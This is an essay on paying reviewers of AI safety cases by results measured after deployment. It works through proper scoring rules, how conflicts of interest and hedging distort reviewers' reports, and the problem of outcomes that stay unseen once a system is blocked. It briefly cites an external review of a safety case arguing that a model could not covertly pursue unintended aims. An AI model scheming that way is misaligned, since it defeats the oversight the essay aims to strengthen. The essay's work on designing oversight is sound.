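# Paying reviewers of AI safety cases by what happens after deployment

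## Safety cases, their reviewers and payment by result

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a stated way. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies. The developer writes the case, an independent reviewer judges whether it holds, and a decision-maker (a regulator, a board, sometimes the developer's own management) approves or blocks deployment. The reviewer gives an opinion before anyone uses the system. Evidence on whether that opinion was accurate comes later, once the system has caused harm or has run for a year or so without causing any.

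Payment by result makes the reviewer's fee depend on evidence gathered after deployment. The aim is to set the fee so that a reviewer who cares only about money has no financial reason to misstate how likely harm is. Formulas with this property have existed since 1950, when meteorologists wanted them for weather forecasts. Unlike a weather forecaster, a reviewer of AI systems may well have a client who wants a favourable prediction. An unfavourable review may also stop the deployment that would have tested it, whereas a forecast does not affect the weather.

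### What a safety case contains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Companies in such industries had traditionally assured safety by following set design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to ask whether the whole system was safe. Under a safety case, the system is instead presumed unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe.

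*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In its sketch for a current AI system, the objective is that the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million. The scope is a model open to anyone with a free online account. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. The evidence is mostly results from tests for dangerous capabilities, along with reports from outside experts who attacked the system.

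Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout design, with the test before release only one step among many, whereas AI safety cases mostly start at the test. They also warn of "paper safety", a safety case that exists to confirm a decision somebody has already made. A good reviewer is one defence against this, if they have a reason to look hard and report what they find.

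### What the reviewer judges

The top claim of a safety case is usually a yes-or-no statement. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked with the claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Nobody can be certain that such a claim is true, so a decision-maker also needs to know how strongly to believe it, which is naturally expressed as a probability. For a fragment of an argument with just seven components, all of which had to hold, Barrett and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% confidence in the whole. They also found it hard to put credible figures on the components.

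A reviewer may doubt a safety case because its argument may be unsound, or because harm may occur even if the argument is sound. Payment by result requires the reviewer to combine both doubts into a single probability of harm. A reviewer who gives the argument an 80% chance of being sound, and who puts the probability of harm at 2% if it is sound and 42% if it is not, has an overall probability of harm of 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.10.

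That number means nothing until someone defines harm. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers describe assessing Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause "severe harm" by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also wanted to know exactly which system the case covered, where the company would use it and how long the argument would stay valid. An ordinary review can get by with some of this left vague, but a contract that pays by result can't, because someone has to decide at the end of the period whether the harm happened.

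### Why both sides lean towards "safe"

The developer wants to release the system, and its staff have spent months convincing themselves that it is safe enough to release. The six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case give both problems, conflicted incentives and confirmation bias, as the reason for outside review.

Outside reviewers are still under pressure to favour the developer if the developer hires them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers currently submit to assessment voluntarily and largely set its terms. An assessor who wants access to the next model has to stay on good terms with the company, and so has a reason to soften a harsh conclusion even if nobody asks. Many of the people with the right expertise also own shares in AI companies. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) adds that in other industries, auditors who hope to sell the client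 further services tend to produce audits that favour the client. These pressures all favour the developer, but the case for them rests on incentives and on other industries, and doesn't measure how much AI reviewers actually soften their conclusions.

The auditing profession usually bars fees that depend on what the auditor finds. Law Journal Newsletters (2005) reported that under Rule 3521 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates company auditors in the United States, an audit firm is no longer independent of a client if it takes a contingent fee from that client. The Illinois General Assembly's *Section 1430.3020 Contingent Fees* defines a contingent fee as one that the client owes only if the accountant reaches a specified finding, or whose amount otherwise depends on the finding. Brundage and colleagues say that payment for AI audits should not depend on the results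 either.

Read literally, the Illinois definition would also cover payment by result, because the fee formula uses the reviewer's report. But a fee of $100,000 for "safe" and nothing for "unsafe" rewards the same answer whatever happens after deployment, while a scored fee pays well for "safe" if no harm follows and badly if harm does. A regulator who wanted to try scored fees would have to write that distinction into the rules. The regulator would also have to decide who pays the reviewer, because scoring doesn't stop a developer from choosing a friendlier reviewer next time.

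### The order of events

Suppose a developer submits a safety case with the claim that no incident of a defined kind will occur within 12 months of deployment. Before the review starts, the payer and the reviewer sign a contract that fixes the kind of incident, the period, the payment formula and the verifying test, meaning whatever will decide for the purpose of payment whether the incident occurred: monitoring, incident reports, an audit or a later experiment. Then:

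1. Report. The reviewer studies the case, comes to believe that the probability of an incident is p, and states a probability r. Only the reviewer knows p. Here p = 0.10.
2. Decision. The decision-maker approves deployment if r is at most 0.05 and blocks it otherwise.
3. Deployment. The system runs for 12 months.
4. Verifying test. The outcome y is 1 if the incident occurred and 0 if it did not.
5. Payment. The reviewer receives a sum that depends on r and y.

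In the textbook version, set out in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026), the expert reports, both sides see the outcome, and the expert gets paid. In safety review, a decision and a deployment come between the report and the outcome, which causes many of the problems with payment by result. To see what the formulas can do at their best, we assume for now that everyone will learn the outcome y whatever the decision-maker decides.

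### Formulas that reward honesty

A scoring rule is any formula S(r, y) that fixes the payment from the report and the outcome. A reviewer with belief p who reports r expects to receive

p × S(r, 1) + (1 − p) × S(r, 0).

The rule is proper if no report gives a higher expected payment than r = p, whatever p is. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one. (Terminology varies a little. Some writers count penalties instead of rewards, and a few say "proper" where most say "strictly proper".)

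A plausible payment rule can reward a reviewer for understating risk. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers paying forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to whatever happened. Under this rule, with a maximum payment of $100,000, a reviewer who believes the probability of an incident is 0.10 and reports it honestly earns $10,000 if the incident occurs and $90,000 if it does not, or $82,000 in expectation. Reporting zero earns nothing if the incident occurs and $100,000 if it does not, or $90,000 in expectation, which is $8,000 more than the honest report.

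The meteorologist Glenn Brier published a rule without this defect in 1950. As a payment it reads

K × [1 − (r − y)²],

where K sets the size of the stakes. The reviewer gets the full K for certainty in the right direction, nothing for certainty in the wrong one, and loses in proportion to the squared error in between.

The proof that it rewards honesty is short. The expected squared error of a report r is

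p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = p(1 − p) + (p − r)².

So the expected payment is

K × [1 − p(1 − p) − (p − r)²].

The reviewer controls only the last term, which is zero when r = p and lowers the reviewer's expected payment otherwise. A false report therefore reduces that expected payment by K(p − r)². The figures below use K = $100,000 and p = 0.10.

| Report r | Paid if no incident | Paid if incident | Expected payment |
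|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $0 | $90,000 |
| 0.05 | $99,750 | $9,750 | $90,750 |
| 0.10 (honest) | $99,000 | $19,000 | $91,000 |
| 0.20 | $96,000 | $36,000 | $90,000 |
| 0.50 | $75,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |

An honest report earns the reviewer, on average, only $250 more than a report of 0.05, which gets the system approved. Because the penalty grows with the square of the error, a small misreport loses the reviewer little money, and here it is enough to change the decision. Most of the $91,000 also doesn't reward careful review, since a reviewer who never opened the safety case could report 0.50 and collect $75,000 for certain.

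The other well-known strictly proper rule, which dates back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, pays according to the logarithm of the probability the reviewer gave to what happened. The payment is a fixed sum plus a scale factor times ln r if the incident occurs, or ln(1 − r) if it does not. Neyman recommends this rule where the difference between a very low and an extremely low probability matters, as it seems to in AI safety. If a reviewer believes the probability is 0.10 but reports 0.001, the expected Brier payment falls by about $980, while the expected logarithmic payment, with a scale factor of $100,000, falls by about $36,700. But a reviewer who reports zero owes an infinite amount if the incident occurs, so any real contract would have to cap the loss or forbid reports near zero. The Brier payment always lies between zero and K.

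### All honest formulas at once

One theorem describes every proper rule. John McCarthy gave a version in 1956 and Leonard Savage another in 1971, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, recount. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved it in a more general form. For a yes-or-no outcome, and leaving aside a technical condition about infinite payments, a rule is proper exactly when some convex function G (one whose graph never bends downwards) generates it as follows:

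S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r) × G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − r × G′(r)

G′ is the slope of G. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, with no straight stretches. For the Brier payment, G(p) = K × [1 − p(1 − p)].

The curve G shows what an honest reviewer expects to earn at each belief, from 0 to 1, that the incident will occur. By reporting r, the reviewer picks the straight line that touches G at r. The line's height at 1 is the payment if the incident occurs, and its height at 0 is the payment if it does not. A reviewer who believes p but reports r therefore expects to earn the line's height at p. Because G is convex, the line never rises above it, so misreporting never increases the reviewer's expected payment. The gap between the curve and the line at p is how much expected payment the reviewer loses by misreporting.

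A strictly proper rule therefore has to pay a well-informed reviewer more, on average, than an ignorant one, because information spreads beliefs out, and a convex curve is higher on average across scattered points than at their mean. The contract's designer can also choose where lying loses the reviewer the most money, by choosing where the curve bends. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, while Wang and Yu describe a V-shaped curve that bends only at one threshold. If the threshold is 0.05 and K is still $100,000, the reviewer gets $95,000 for a report above 0.05 if the incident occurs, $5,000 for a report of 0.05 or less if it does not, and otherwise nothing. A reviewer who believes the probability is 0.10 expects $9,500 from a report above the threshold and $4,500 from a report of 0.05, so the lie that cost $250 now costs $5,000. But the payer learns only which side of the threshold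 the reviewer's belief is on, since a reviewer who believes 0.10 loses nothing by reporting 0.60.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010) note in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* that the theorists who devise methods for eliciting people's probabilities also stress that these methods rely on strong auxiliary assumptions. Using such methods with a reviewer of safety cases involves five of these assumptions.

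The reviewer must have no other stake in the decision or the outcome. Under the Brier payment, if the prospect of repeat business is worth more than $250 to the reviewer, reporting 0.05 becomes the better choice.

Someone must observe the outcome whatever the decision-maker decides. This fails in the example because the honest report of 0.10 blocks deployment, so no system runs for 12 months and there is no y from which to calculate the $91,000. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gives a general form of this warning for a Brier-type score on language models' explanations of their own answers. The score is strictly proper when the check does not depend on the report, but properness is not enough when it does.

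The test used to check a reviewer's predictions must be correct. If monitoring misses half of all incidents, the reviewer earns the most by predicting how many incidents the monitors will find, which is fewer than actually occur.

The payment must be large enough, and come soon enough, to make weeks of careful reading worth the reviewer's time. A difference of $250, paid a year later, is unlikely to be enough.

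Lastly, the reviewer must care only about the average payment, not how much it varies. With an honest report of 0.10, the payment differs by $80,000 depending on whether the incident occurs. A cautious reviewer will give up some expected income to narrow that gap by moving the report towards 0.50. This reviewer therefore overstates the danger, unlike one who wants to please a client.

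## Theory: reviewers who gain or lose by the decision or the outcome

Besides the fee, a reviewer may have a stake in the decision to approve or block deployment, such as repeat business from a satisfied developer, or a stake in the outcome, such as shares in the developer that would fall in value if the harm occurred. A reviewer who wants approval has a reason to understate the probability of harm, but one who would be poorer after an incident has a reason to overstate it, because reporting a higher probability brings a larger fee if an incident occurs, which offsets some of the loss.

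### Outbidding a stake in the decision

In the earlier example, a reviewer whose estimate is 0.10 loses only $250 by reporting 0.05 to get the system approved. If approval is worth $5,000 to this reviewer, the lie leaves them $4,750 better off. With the same stake, a reviewer whose estimate is anywhere between 0.05 and about 0.27 does best to report 0.05, because the lie costs them less than $5,000.

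The payer could deter the lie by raising K. The lie lowers the reviewer's expected fee by K × 0.05², or K/400, so K would have to exceed $2 million. An honest reviewer would then expect a fee of $1.82 million. The payer can reduce that fee without changing the incentives by subtracting a fixed sum from every payment. Subtracting $1.5 million lowers the expected fee to $320,000, but the reviewer would then owe $1.12 million if the incident occurred.

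Even with K = $2 million, a reviewer with a $5,000 stake is deterred from lying only at beliefs of 0.10 and above. For a reviewer who believes 0.06, reporting 0.05 costs K/10,000, so K would have to exceed $50 million, and no finite K deters lying at every belief above the threshold. The V-shaped payment curve, which bends only at the threshold, does better because the reviewer's expected loss from lying grows in proportion to the error instead of its square. For the same $5,000 stake, it deters lying at beliefs above 0.10 with K = $100,000 and above 0.075 with K = $200,000.

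### Hedging against the outcome

Now suppose the reviewer doesn't care about approval, but an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to them if the incident occurred. Perhaps most of their savings are in the developer's shares. They choose r to maximise

2p × S(r, 1) + (1 − p) × S(r, 0),

which is the problem an honest reviewer would face with a belief of 2p/(1 + p). For p = 0.10 that is about 0.18. Compared with an honest report, reporting 0.18 gives up about $2,300 of the fee if there is no incident and adds about $14,100 if there is one. On average the reviewer loses $669, which is in effect an insurance premium.

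Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analysed this problem in a 1988 paper that later became a book chapter, *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999). Their "no-stakes condition" requires that the expert has nothing else to gain or lose from whether the event occurs. An expert who values every dollar equally reports honestly even without this condition, since the report can't change what happens to any shares the expert holds. Now suppose that an extra dollar matters more to the expert after losing money. If the no-stakes condition holds, choices between lotteries still reveal the expert's true belief, but a scoring rule does so only as the payments approach zero. If the condition fails, none of the procedures that Kadane and Winkler studied is reliable.

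Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, extended the analysis to every proper scoring rule and tested it on 301 people in Burkina Faso. Participants stated probabilities for rolls of two ten-sided dice and received a Brier-type payment of up to 4,000 francs, then about $9. Some were also offered a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event occurred, the reverse of a reviewer who loses money after an incident. As the theory predicts, those offered a bonus reported lower probabilities than a control group, and the larger bonus had the larger effect. But the shift was smaller than predicted, and for the least likely events there was no obvious difference. A reviewer of a reasonably safe system would be estimating probabilities in that low range, so the figure of 0.18 is better read as what a calculating reviewer would report than as a forecast of what people would report.

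The reviewer may also acquire a stake after signing the contract. Armantier and Treich consider an expert who can bet on the event and makes a profit of k dollars per dollar bet if it occurs. Over a range of beliefs, a risk-averse expert adjusts the size of the bet but always reports a probability of 1/(1 + k). With k = 19, the report is 0.05 throughout that range, so the payer learns the odds on offer but not where in the range the reviewer's belief lies. A contract for safety reviews should therefore forbid trading in the developer's shares, including bets that they will fall.

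If one reviewer has both stakes, they don't cancel out. Suppose money is worth twice as much to a reviewer after an incident, and the reviewer also wants approval. The honest report is 0.10, but however large the approval stake, the reviewer does best by reporting either 0.18, the best hedge, or 0.05, which gets the system approved. Moving from 0.18 to 0.05 is worthwhile only if approval is worth more than about $1,740, compared with $250 for a reviewer who doesn't need insurance. So a reviewer with a $1,000 stake in approval still reports 0.18, while one with a $5,000 stake reports 0.05.

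### Recovering a belief when the stake is hidden

A payer who sees a report of 0.18 can't tell whether the reviewer believes 0.18 or believes 0.10 and is hedging. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. She would value money more if he recovered and they could spend it together, so her bets reflect that preference as well as her belief. A reviewer's report can be biased in either direction. If a catastrophe would make money worth half as much to the reviewer, one who believes 0.10 would report about 0.053.

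According to Armantier and Treich, Karni and Safra proved in 1995 that methods based on how people trade off payments between outcomes can't recover beliefs without bias if a person's stake in the outcome can't be observed. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) gives two ways around this. One works out the person's stake from other choices before asking for the probability. The other assumes there is a limit to how much anything can matter to the person, and approaches the true belief as the payments grow very large. Tsakas objects that this requires either extreme costs or hypothetical answers.

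His own method uses a proxy, a second fact that is related to the outcome but doesn't matter to the person once the outcome is known. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the developer adds a further safeguard, and the reviewer believes the safeguard would cut the probability of an incident from 0.10 to 0.05. The payer asks the reviewer how likely it is that the safeguard was missing if an incident occurs, and how likely if none does. Money has a constant value to the reviewer within each case, so a scoring rule can elicit both answers, here 0.667 and 0.486. Since the overall chance of a missing safeguard is 0.5, the payer can then calculate the reviewer's belief that the probability of an incident without the safeguard is 0.10.

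But these calculations are very sensitive to small changes in the answers when harm is rare. If the reviewer gives the second answer as 0.476, one percentage point lower, the payer recovers a belief of 0.16. The method also doesn't correct for a stake in the decision, because a reviewer who wants approval can skew both answers to get it.

### Deducting the gain from the decision

If the payer knows what approval is worth to the reviewer, deducting that amount from the reviewer's pay for an approval is cheaper than outbidding it. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a hired banquet hall if the forecast probability of rain is too high. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor can make the forecaster honest by deducting from the forecaster's pay whatever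 the forecaster gains from her choice of venue.

In symbols, let b(d, y) be the value to the expert of decision d when the outcome is y. A compensation rule pays

C(r, y) = S(r, y) − b(d(r), y),

where S is a proper scoring rule and d(r) is the decision that follows from report r. The expert receives C from the payer and b from the decision, and the two add up to S(r, y). The decision has dropped out of the sum, and since S is proper, honesty is again the best policy. Boutilier also proved the converse, that every rule which makes honesty optimal for such an expert has this form.

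With K = $100,000 and an approval worth $5,000, the reviewer who believes 0.10 now faces this choice:

| Report | Decision | Expected Brier payment | Gain from decision | Deduction | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (honest) | Block | $91,000 | $0 | $0 | $91,000 |
| 0.05 | Approve | $90,750 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $90,750 |

The lie again costs $250, with K still at $100,000. The reviewer doesn't need to know the threshold in advance, because the payer can promise to deduct the value of whatever decision follows. Keeping the threshold secret without the deduction is a weaker defence, because a reviewer can guess roughly where it is.

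The value of b may depend on the outcome. Suppose the reviewer's shares gain $8,000 if the system is approved and runs safely, and lose $22,000 if it is approved and an incident occurs. If the reviewer puts the chance of an incident at 0.10, approval is again worth $5,000 on average. To offset this, the payer would deduct $8,000 if the system runs safely and add $22,000 if an incident occurs, thereby taking over the risk on the shares. Making the reviewer sell the shares first would be simpler.

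Boutilier assumes that everyone observes the outcome whatever the decision-maker decides. This holds in the example of the mayor's forecaster, because everyone can see whether it rains, wherever the ceremony takes place. Boutilier also adds the fee and the private gain dollar for dollar, so his rule doesn't remove the hedging motive of a reviewer who values money more after an incident.

### What the payer has to spend

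A reviewer who would answer honestly may still refuse the contract. Boutilier distinguishes two conditions for taking part. Under weak participation, an honest reviewer never expects to owe the payer money, whatever they believe. Even so, they may prefer to stay away and hope that the decision-maker approves the system anyway. The stricter condition, strong participation, requires that an honest reviewer's expected payment plus gain from the decision is never lower than what they would expect from their favourite decision with no contract.

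In the example, the reviewer's favourite decision is approval, worth $5,000. An honest reviewer expects a total of at least $75,000 whatever their belief, so both conditions hold, and they would still hold if the payer subtracted $70,000 from every payment. The reviewer who puts the probability of an incident at 0.10 would then expect $21,000 but would owe $51,000 after an incident, so the payer could make this saving only with a reviewer who can pay that much.

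The cheapest rule that satisfies strong participation pays $5,000 when the reviewer's report blocks the system and nothing when it leads to approval. The reviewer ends up with a total of $5,000 with either report, so they neither gain nor lose by being honest and have no reason to study the safety case.

The deduction becomes a problem when the stake is large. Suppose the developer's future business is worth $5 million to the reviewer. With K at $100,000, a reviewer whose report leads to approval would owe the payer at least $4.9 million, and nobody would volunteer for that. To satisfy strong participation, the payer must guarantee a total of at least $5 million at every belief, which means paying about that much whenever the system is blocked. Boutilier calls this amount the expert's maximum utility gap, and says the payment isn't worthwhile unless the decision matters much more to the payer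 than to the expert. Paying it is still far cheaper than outbidding the stake, which would require K above $2 billion.

Such a deduction also closely resembles the contingent fees that auditing rules prohibit, because the reviewer is paid less for a favourable finding. It is meant to cancel an existing bias, but a regulator would have to be confident that the bias exists and of how large it is.

### When the payer knows the stake only roughly

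Suppose the payer knows only a range for each decision's value to the reviewer, and no range is wider than d. The payer must deduct an estimate of that value. Boutilier shows that a reviewer can gain at most d by lying if the payer uses a uniform rule, which takes every estimate from the same point in its range, such as the lower end or the midpoint. If the points differ, the reviewer can gain up to 2d, because the payer may deduct too much for one decision and too little for another.

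Since a lie costs K(r − p)² under the Brier payment, and the reviewer won't pay more than d for it,

|r − p| ≤ √(d/K).

If d is $1,000 and K is $100,000, the report may be wrong by as much as 0.10, so a reviewer who believes 0.15 might report 0.05. With a mistake of only $250 in the deduction, the reviewer who believes 0.10 might also report 0.05. To keep the error within 0.01, the payer would have to know the stake to within $10 or raise K to $10 million. This is hard because the possible error varies with the square root of d, so knowing the stake ten times more precisely reduces the error only by a factor of about three.

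A different payment curve helps. Boutilier points out that lies matter only when they change the decision, so the curve should bend most sharply near the threshold. Under the V-shaped rule, with the same d and K, only reviewers with beliefs between 0.05 and 0.06 can gain by reporting a belief below the threshold.

He adds that lies close to the threshold do limited damage, because the decision-maker is nearly indifferent there. The size of the damage depends on the stakes. A threshold of 0.05 would suit a decision-maker who gains $5 million from a safe deployment and loses $95 million from an incident. Approving a system with a 0.06 probability of an incident would then lose $1 million in expectation, and approving one with a 0.15 probability would lose $10 million. So the choice of curve matters a good deal even when the reviewer's fee stays the same.

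Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, proved that no payment formula can make reports exactly honest without knowledge of the stake if the decision depends on the report. Suppose two reviewers gain $4,500 and $5,500 from approval, and either could hold any belief. When they hold the same belief and report it honestly, they receive the same payment after each outcome. Their expected totals therefore change at the same rate as the belief changes, and the gap between the totals stays constant. That gap is $1,000 times the probability of approval, so the probability must be the same at every belief. The proof also covers decisions made partly at random, which Boutilier had suggested as a way to restore honesty when the stake is uncertain. Randomness can make lies smaller, but it can't remove them for both reviewers at once.

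The payer can ask about a reviewer's stake as well as her belief. In Cowgill's leading example, a manager who wants her firm to expand a factory agrees to pay a charge if the expansion goes ahead and demand turns out to be low. She then wants the expansion only if her private gain exceeds the charge she expects to pay. In a safety review with a $100,000 charge for an incident after approval, a reviewer who gains $5,000 from approval would seek it only if she put the probability of an incident at 0.05 or less. A reviewer who gains $20,000 would seek approval at probabilities up to 0.20. A firm may accept that a manager's enthusiasm influences an investment, but a safety regulator presumably wouldn't want riskier systems to pass because their reviewers had more to gain.

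Narrowing down the stake also helps less than one would expect. In Cowgill's factory model, the firm loses profit by not knowing the stake. Once the range of possible stakes is small, this loss shrinks with the two-thirds power of the range, so cutting the range to an eighth reduces the loss only to a quarter. Like Boutilier, Cowgill assumes that the outcome becomes known whatever the firm decides, so these results describe the easier version of the safety reviewer's problem.

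### Stakes that money may not measure

The value b can include things other than money. The conference version of Boutilier's paper, *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2012), gives the example of a division head who gains influence in the company if a project goes ahead and loses power if the product fails. But the payer makes the deduction in dollars, so they must first put a price on the influence.

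This could be very difficult for reviewers of AI safety cases. A reviewer may hope for a job at the developer, or feel loyal to former colleagues there. Another may think that AI development is moving too fast and welcome any delay. Suppose a blocked deployment is worth $5,000 to this second reviewer, who believes the probability of an incident is 0.03. Reporting 0.051 blocks the system and lowers the reviewer's expected payment by about $44. To restore the incentive to report honestly, the payer would have to offer the reviewer $5,000 for an approval, which would look like a bribe to outsiders. Someone who thinks a deployment might kill many people may value stopping it at far more than $5,000, or refuse to put a price on it. The payer's range of estimates is then so wide that the bound on misreporting is useless.

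People may also use a report to express an attitude. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, discusses American Democrats and Republicans, who give very different probabilities for political events even when they are paid for accuracy. Some may be "cheerleading", exaggerating their forecasts in favour of their own side, while others may sincerely believe what they report. A scoring rule can at best correct the cheerleading. If years at an AI company have made a reviewer too confident in its safety work, the decision-maker will get an overconfident report even when the reviewer is honest.

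Tsakas offers a way to detect misreporting without measuring the stake, by asking one extra question. The payer first elicits the probability with a scoring rule that rewards the reviewer with chances to win a prize. The payer then picks an action that everyone agrees would make the event more likely, such as funding an extra safeguard if the event is "no incident". Finally, the reviewer chooses between two coin tosses. The first yields either both the prize and the safeguard or neither, and the second yields exactly one of them. A reviewer who values the prize more when there is no incident will choose the first toss, because it pairs the prize with the safeguard, and has understated the probability of an incident. A reviewer who is hedging will choose the second toss and has overstated that probability.

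This reveals the direction of the bias but not its size. It also works only for stakes in the outcome. A reviewer who wants approval to win repeat business may value the prize equally with or without an incident, and would then pass the test while lying about the risk. A reviewer who understood the purpose of the question could also answer it strategically.

### Choosing reviewers with little at stake

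Boutilier advises decision-makers to use experts whose interests in the decision are small or well aligned with the decision-maker's, or who can be compelled to give a forecast. The conference version adds that outside consultants usually have little stake in specific decisions. That seems too optimistic for AI safety, given the dependence on developers that Brundage and colleagues describe, since a reviewer with few possible clients has a lot to lose by annoying one of them.

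A "small" stake must also be small compared with what the reviewer would lose by lying. Boutilier compares the expert's stake with the decision-maker's, which is the right test of whether the payer can afford compensation. But a payer who selects reviewers to avoid compensating them needs a stricter test. Under the Brier payment in the example, the stake would have to be below $250, and many people would pay more than that to avoid an awkward conversation with a former colleague. The V-shaped rule raises the limit to $5,000 for a belief of 0.10, which is much easier to meet.

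An aligned reviewer wants approval at exactly the beliefs for which the decision-maker would grant it, and so needs no compensation. A reviewer can care about safety without being aligned. One who would approve a system only if their belief were below 0.01 has a reason to exaggerate whenever their belief lies between 0.01 and the official threshold of 0.05. This makes alignment hard to judge, because the decision-maker may think well of the reviewer's motives and still be acting on a false number.

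Choosing disinterested reviewers can also mean losing expertise. Boutilier argues that decision-makers often can't ignore conflicted experts, because the people who know most about a decision tend to have an interest in it. Excluding everyone who has worked for an AI company, owns shares in one or has campaigned against one might leave reviewers who are easy for a developer to mislead.

The payer can instead reduce the stakes of reviewers who know the subject. A regulator could assign reviewers, require them to sell their shares before the review, and bar them from working for the developer for some years afterwards. Assigning reviewers and barring later work both weaken the hope of future business, which is probably the hardest stake to estimate. If the remaining stake is small and the payer can estimate it, a compensation rule with a sharp bend at the threshold can deal with most of it.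 The payer has no such estimate to deduct for a reviewer with strong convictions about AI, or for a firm that depends on one developer's contracts.

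## Theory: results that are seen only if the system is deployed

A reviewer with no stake in the decision or the outcome may still have a reason to misreport, because a blocked system never produces the outcome y on which the payment depends. The missing outcome also hides the mistake of blocking a safe system, whereas wrongly approving a system may lead to an incident that everyone sees.

### A fee for blocked cases

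The contract has to state what the reviewer earns if the system is blocked. Suppose that is a fixed fee, and that a report of 0.05 or less gets the system approved and earns the usual Brier payment with K = $100,000. If the reviewer's belief p is above 0.05, the best report that still gets the system approved is 0.05, which pays $99,750 − $90,000p on average.

If the fee is zero, every reviewer prefers approval. Even a reviewer who thinks the probability of an incident is 0.5 expects $54,750 from reporting 0.05. With a fee of $80,000, reviewers who put the probability as high as about 0.22 still get the system approved. A fee of $99,000 leads reviewers to block systems that should pass. A reviewer who puts the probability at 0.03 expects $97,090 from an honest report, which is less than the fee, so they block the system, as does anyone who puts it above about 0.01.

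The fee should equal what the reviewer expects to earn from approval when p is at the threshold of 0.05. A reviewer who believes p is 0.05 and reports it expects K × (1 − 0.05 × 0.95) = $95,250, so that is the right fee. The expected payment from approval falls as p rises, so approval pays the reviewer more than the fee below the threshold and less above it.

| Belief p | Best report that gets approval | Expected payment from approval | Fee for a block | Better choice |
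|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.03 | $97,090 | $95,250 | Approve |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | $95,250 | $95,250 | Either |
| 0.06 | 0.05 | $94,350 | $95,250 | Block |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | $90,750 | $95,250 | Block |

At p = 0.10, lying now costs the reviewer $4,500, compared with $250 when everyone sees the outcome whether or not the system is deployed. This still would not deter a reviewer who gains $5,000 from approval, so the payer would also need a compensation rule.

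The drawback is that the reviewer gets the same $95,250 for any report above 0.05. A reviewer whose actual estimate is 0.06 loses nothing by reporting 0.60. The decision-maker learns that the system failed the review but not by how much, and the developer can't tell from the reported number whether a small fix would be enough. A reviewer who never opened the safety case can also block the system and collect $95,250 for certain.

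Uncertainty about the threshold would help a little. Suppose the reviewer thinks the threshold could be either 0.05 or 0.15, and the payer promises the matching fee, $95,250 or $87,250. A reviewer whose true estimate is 0.10 does best to report exactly 0.10, in case the threshold is 0.15 and the system is deployed and the report scored. But this works only while the reviewer thinks a system with a report of 0.10 might be deployed.

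### Why deployment must always have some chance

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no payment formula is strictly proper if the forecasts fully determine the decision. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) extended this to decisions made partly at random. In its model, an expert forecasts the outcome of each possible action, the decision-maker takes one action, and the payment can depend on which action was taken. As with ordinary scoring rules, every proper formula comes from a convex curve, but here the curve must also be flat with respect to forecasts about any action the decision-maker has no chance of taking.

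In the example, the reviewer's expected payment follows the Brier curve down to $95,250 at the threshold and stays there above it. No choice of fee could therefore reward accuracy above the threshold. The $95,250 fee still meets a weaker standard, which Chen and Kash call quasi-strictly proper. Under this standard, honesty is strictly best for the action that the decision-maker takes, and lying about the other actions never raises the expected payment.

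Chen and Kash also proved that a strictly proper formula exists whenever every action has some chance of being taken. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), Chen, Kash and colleagues showed that this condition is necessary when several experts forecast in a market. There are exceptions with a single expert, but Chen, Kash and colleagues doubt that these would be useful in practice.

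They divide the score by the chance that the action is taken. They compare this to marking by a teaching assistant who has time for only one question on each exam. Students will neglect a question that the assistant rarely marks, unless it counts for correspondingly more when it is marked.

Suppose a lottery deploys 1% of the systems that receive a report above 0.05. The payer multiplies the Brier payment by 100 for the deployed systems and pays nothing for the other 99%. A reviewer who believes and reports 0.10 gets $9.9 million if the lottery deploys the system and no incident follows, and $1.9 million if one does. The expected payment is $91,000, the same as if the outcome were always seen. The reviewer again loses money in expectation by exaggerating to 0.60, but the expected loss from reporting 0.05 returns to $250.

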